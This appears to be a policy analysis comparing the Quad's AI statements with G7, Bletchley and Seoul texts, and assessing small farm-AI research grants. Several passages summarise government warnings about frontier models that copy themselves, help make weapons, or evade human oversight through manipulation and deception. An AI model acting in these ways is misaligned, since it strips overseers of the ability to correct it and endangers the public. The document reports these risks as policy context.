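This is a small budget for research that involves robots, drones and field trials in several countries. An American team with $400,000 for three years has about $133,000 a year, enough for one or two junior researchers and some travel. Iowa State's AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture started in 2021 with $20 million in federal funding. George Mason University (2024) described a single four-year, $40 million project on AI in farming at the Indian Institute of Technology in Ropar, about six times the combined budget of all the AI-ENGAGE projects. The $85 million that the Quad's ministers announced in October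 2026 is about 13 times that combined budget.

Grants of this size make more sense as a supplement to work a university has already begun. Pest-ID is the product of more than ten years of research, and She's group at Purdue had already built a robot that picks strawberries. He told Inside INdiana Business that the new grant gave him something he had lacked before, partners to test his methods with in orchards in different countries.

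### Results by late 2026

AI-ENGAGE has few results to report yet. In April 2026 farmers were testing Pest-ID as a web page, and the researchers hoped to turn it into a phone app. The tool works, mostly thanks to earlier grants. In August, Food Online's *Missouri S&T Researcher Leads International AI Project To Protect Corn And Rice* (2026) announced that a doctoral student would help install a pest-detection instrument in Missouri and Indiana that autumn. No team has reported higher yields or lower pesticide use.

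It would be early for such results, because most crops have only one harvest a year. The American grant for BRIDGE ends in 2027 and the one for HARVEST in February 2028. Purdue has until September 2028, but She expected to spend one to two years in the laboratory before taking the robots into an orchard. If he needs the full two years, his team will have one growing season left to test them there.

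## Safety and frontier risk: the Quad beside the G7 and the AI summits

The Quad's leaders have never named a harm from AI in a Quad summit statement, though all four governments have done so elsewhere. In November 2023 they joined a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and six months later their ministers warned of models that help people make biological weapons or that evade human control.

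### Two texts from Hiroshima, May 2023

The G7 brings together Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. Its leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, and the Quad's leaders issued their own statement on the sidelines (The Japan Times, 2023). Joe Biden and Fumio Kishida agreed to both texts. The table sets the White House's text of the G7 communiqué beside the Quad's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia* (White House, 2023).

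| Subject | G7 leaders | Quad leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | "multi-stakeholder approaches to the development of standards for AI" | "multi-stakeholder approaches to the development of technology standards" |
| Trust | "the common vision and goal of trustworthy AI" | Telecommunications that are "open, interoperable, trusted and secure" |
| Generative AI, which produces text, images and the like | A need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges" | Nothing |
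| Next step | Talks on generative AI by the end of 2023 | Joint farm research "through emerging technologies" |

The G7 and Quad leaders made almost the same commitment on standards, but the G7 commitment was about AI, while the Quad's was about technology in general. Biden and Kishida were clearly willing to discuss AI at a summit that week.

The G7's wording was still mild. The leaders did not mention weapons or loss of control, and they listed disinformation only as one possible topic for the talks. They also had far more room than the Quad leaders, whose whole statement fits on six pages. The G7's paragraph on AI starts on page 21 of its communiqué. The difference in May was that the G7 leaders gave their ministers a task and a deadline.

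### What the G7 made of it

The task became the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders issued a statement, published by the White House, welcoming the process's two main products, guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, and promising to keep both up to date. On 1 December, digital ministers endorsed a wider framework that included the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the framework as a sign that governments were starting to agree on responsible AI development.

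The code, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, asks developers to take eleven actions. The central ones work roughly like this:

1. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it at several points, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful.
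2. The testers look for particular dangers. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the ability to find and exploit security holes, control over critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.
3. The developer reduces the risks it has found and publishes a report on each significant new release, including the model's limits and the results of the tests.
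4. After release, it watches for misuse and shares information about incidents with other developers and with governments.

The code also asks developers to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The code is voluntary, and each country may apply it in its own way. When the G7 governments issued it, they promised to work on monitoring tools but did not create an inspector. A developer could therefore endorse the code and do little, although outsiders could check the claims in its public reports.

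### Nine texts compared

The next table compares four Quad leaders' statements with five texts from the G7 and the first two international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. An answer is "yes" only if the passage is about AI.

| Text | Does it name a harm from AI? | Severe risk from the most capable models? | Requests to developers? | Testing, reporting or a scientific body? | Follow-up on AI? |
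|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad, Washington 2021 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Quad, Hiroshima 2023 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Quad, Wilmington 2024 | No | No | No | No | Research projects only |
| Quad, Manila 2026 | No | No | No | No | SI Accelerator only |
| G7 communiqué, May 2023 | Yes, disinformation | No | Only in general terms | No, only talks | Yes, by the end of 2023 |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Yes | Yes, including weapons and self-copying models | Yes, eleven voluntary actions | Yes, tests and public reports by developers | Yes, reviews and monitoring tools |
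| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes, including misuse and loss of control | Yes, safety testing and openness | Yes, a research network | Yes, another summit in 2024 |
| Seoul leaders' texts, 2024 | Only in general terms | No | Yes, a special responsibility for frontier AI | Yes, a network of safety institutes | Yes, a summit in France |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes, weapons and evasion of human oversight | Yes, to assess and reduce harm | Yes, shared testing guidelines | Yes, proposals on risk thresholds |

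The Quad says little about AI safety. On AI, its leaders have committed only to projects that use or spread the technology. Quad ministers expressed support for other groups' safety work in Tokyo in 2024, but neither the ministers' statements nor the fact sheets contain any commitments by the Quad itself on testing or severe risk.

The strict rule for a "yes" counts against the Quad in two places. At Wilmington, the leaders expressed concern about terrorists using "new and emerging technologies". In Manila, they acknowledged a "rapid increase in the number and scale of cyber incidents", according to the Prime Minister of Australia. The drafters may well have had AI in mind both times, but a developer or regulator could not learn from either passage what the four governments expect of AI.

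Like the Quad leaders' statements, the leaders' texts from Seoul leave out specific severe harms. Australia's Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three Seoul texts. The leaders wrote broadly about safety, innovation and inclusivity. A day later, their ministers warned that a model might help non-state actors to develop chemical or biological weapons, or might escape oversight through "manipulation and deception". Leaders can therefore leave such specifics to ministers without neglecting safety. However, the Seoul leaders also backed safety institutes and joint research, and the Quad's leaders have backed neither.

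The G7 and summit texts in the table are all from 2023 and 2024, so they make a fair comparison for Hiroshima and Wilmington but a weaker one for Manila. Governments' interests had shifted by then, and the summits' names had changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Which Quad members signed

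*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists all four Quad countries and China. The listed countries agreed that frontier AI could cause great harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", and that its developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

India is missing from a second Bletchley text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). That statement came from a smaller meeting of ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Australia, Japan and the United States took part.

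The same ten countries and the European Union agreed to both leaders' texts in Seoul. This suggests that the hosts kept a fixed group for the leaders' sessions and that India was outside it from the start. The lists do not show whether India declined or was never invited. India did join the other three Quad members in the Seoul ministers' statement, which contains the most detailed warning about frontier risk of any summit text in the table.

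In a statement of intent on safety science, one of the Seoul leaders' texts, the governments outlined how a network of AI safety institutes could share information about what models can do, track incidents and build tests together. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models or develops ways to test them. The United States and Japan already had institutes by then, according to the UK government. The network formally began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Japan and the United States, but not India, among its founding members.

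Three months later, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. India, which co-chaired the summit with France, signed it, as did Australia and Japan. Australia and Japan are therefore the only Quad members to have joined every one of these efforts.

### Trusted AI and trustworthy AI

In Manila the Quad's leaders promised to spread "trusted" AI, whereas the G7 leaders had written of "trustworthy" AI. The two words can lead to different decisions, even though they sound interchangeable.

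Suppose a health ministry on a Pacific island is choosing between a Chinese company's AI model and an American company's. Independent testers have found the Chinese model accurate, secure and hard to misuse, while the American company has published no test results. The ministry has better evidence that the Chinese model is trustworthy, meaning that it behaves well, but it would choose the American one if it wanted trusted AI in the sense of AI from a friendly supplier. If it cares about both, it would ask the American company for its test results, and might also worry about where the Chinese company keeps patients' data.

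The 2026 wording mostly fits the supplier reading. In the Manila text, "trusted" describes access, deployment and technical assistance, none of which depends on how a model performs in tests. The leaders also used the word for undersea cables, where the usual concern is who builds and controls them. At the summit, Donald Trump also spoke about who should lead in AI, saying he wanted it to be "dominated by nations that share our values", according to ChinaTechNews's *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026).

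The Quad's earlier texts make the distinction less clear. The leaders were already using the supposedly stricter word for suppliers in 2021, when they promoted "trustworthy vendors" (White House, *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia*, 2021). In 2024 they promised to bring "trusted technology solutions" to the region and went straight on to Open RAN (White House, *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia*, 2024). This vocabulary seems to come from the argument about Chinese 5G equipment.

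A supplier test has some value because a hostile government could use a company under its control to collect data or cut off a service, and no test of the model's answers would reveal that. But friendly suppliers can also sell unsafe models. Without a definition, officials running the SI Accelerator could apply either test, both or neither.

### Why the Quad says so little

The Quad's texts give no reason for the omission, so any explanation is partly inference. The simplest is that its members already deal with AI safety in other forums and see no need to repeat the work. The Quad's foreign ministers gave this some support in Tokyo in 2024, when they cited other groups' work on AI governance. The explanation fits Japan and the United States best, because they belong to the G7. Australia does not, but it was in the smaller group at Bletchley and Seoul and in the network of institutes. India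 was in none of these, so the Quad could have allowed it to join the technical work on testing that the other three were already doing together. The explanation also became weaker in 2026, when the ministers dropped their references to the other forums.

Another explanation is that AI safety is a poor fit for the Quad's kind of work. *Takeaways from the 2024 Quad Leaders’ Summit* (2024), by the Perth USAsia Centre, an Australian think tank, argues that the Quad concentrates on subjects such as health, infrastructure and clean energy partly to show that it works for the region and is more than one side in a contest between great powers. Health is especially convenient because the four countries agree on it easily and it does not invite accusations of ganging up on China. The Centre does not discuss AI, so extending its argument to AI safety is an inference, but a plausible one, because a paragraph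 on self-copying models does not give the leaders something to show for a summit in the way a cancer programme does.

A preference for practical projects can't by itself explain why the Quad leaders did not name AI as a danger at Wilmington, where they discussed nuclear weapons, disinformation, cyber attacks and terrorism at some length. Safety work can also be a regional project. The Seoul ministers pointed out that methods for testing AI need to account for different languages and cultures, and few groups are better placed than the Quad to help with that in Asia and the Pacific.

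Rivalry with China may better explain the 2026 texts. A government that wants the region to adopt its own companies' AI before China's has reason to stress access and speed, and little reason to advertise the dangers of what it is offering. This is an inference from Trump's remarks and the wording of the Accelerator. Such a government could still care about safety, since buyers might prefer tested products.

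A third possible explanation is that India puts access to AI and economic development first, and the other three members avoid safety language that might seem to hinder either. India's absence from the leaders' texts at Bletchley and Seoul is consistent with this, as is Narendra Modi's statement in Manila that the Quad's aim was to provide "trusted solutions" for the region. But the evidence is thin. India joined both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, which contain much stronger warnings than the Quad would have needed, and nothing in the public record shows India blocking a sentence on AI safety in a Quad text.

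The change of US policy in 2025 could explain why the Quad's ministers stopped citing other groups' safety work. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration within weeks of Trump's return to office. Washington may also have asked the Quad to drop its earlier language, but this too is an inference. The policy change cannot explain why the Quad statements from Hiroshima and Wilmington named no harm from AI. Biden agreed to both, though his government also joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Most likely, habit and a focus on projects kept AI safety out of the leaders' statements until 2024, and the new US policy then led the ministers to drop the little they had said about it.

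Some readers will see this as a missed opportunity. The Diplomat came close to that view in 2025 when it urged Quad members to share best practice on complying with technology regulations, though that request was narrower. Extending the criticism to AI safety is an inference, but the case is fairly strong because all four governments had already agreed on the substance at Bletchley and Seoul. The Quad's leaders could have reused wording that their own officials had cleared. However, repeating a warning in another communiqué would not have made any model safer.

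That reply is weaker for the SI Accelerator, which comes with funding. The four governments could pay only for models whose developers publish the test results already recommended in the G7 code. They have not published the Accelerator's terms, so they may yet include such a condition.
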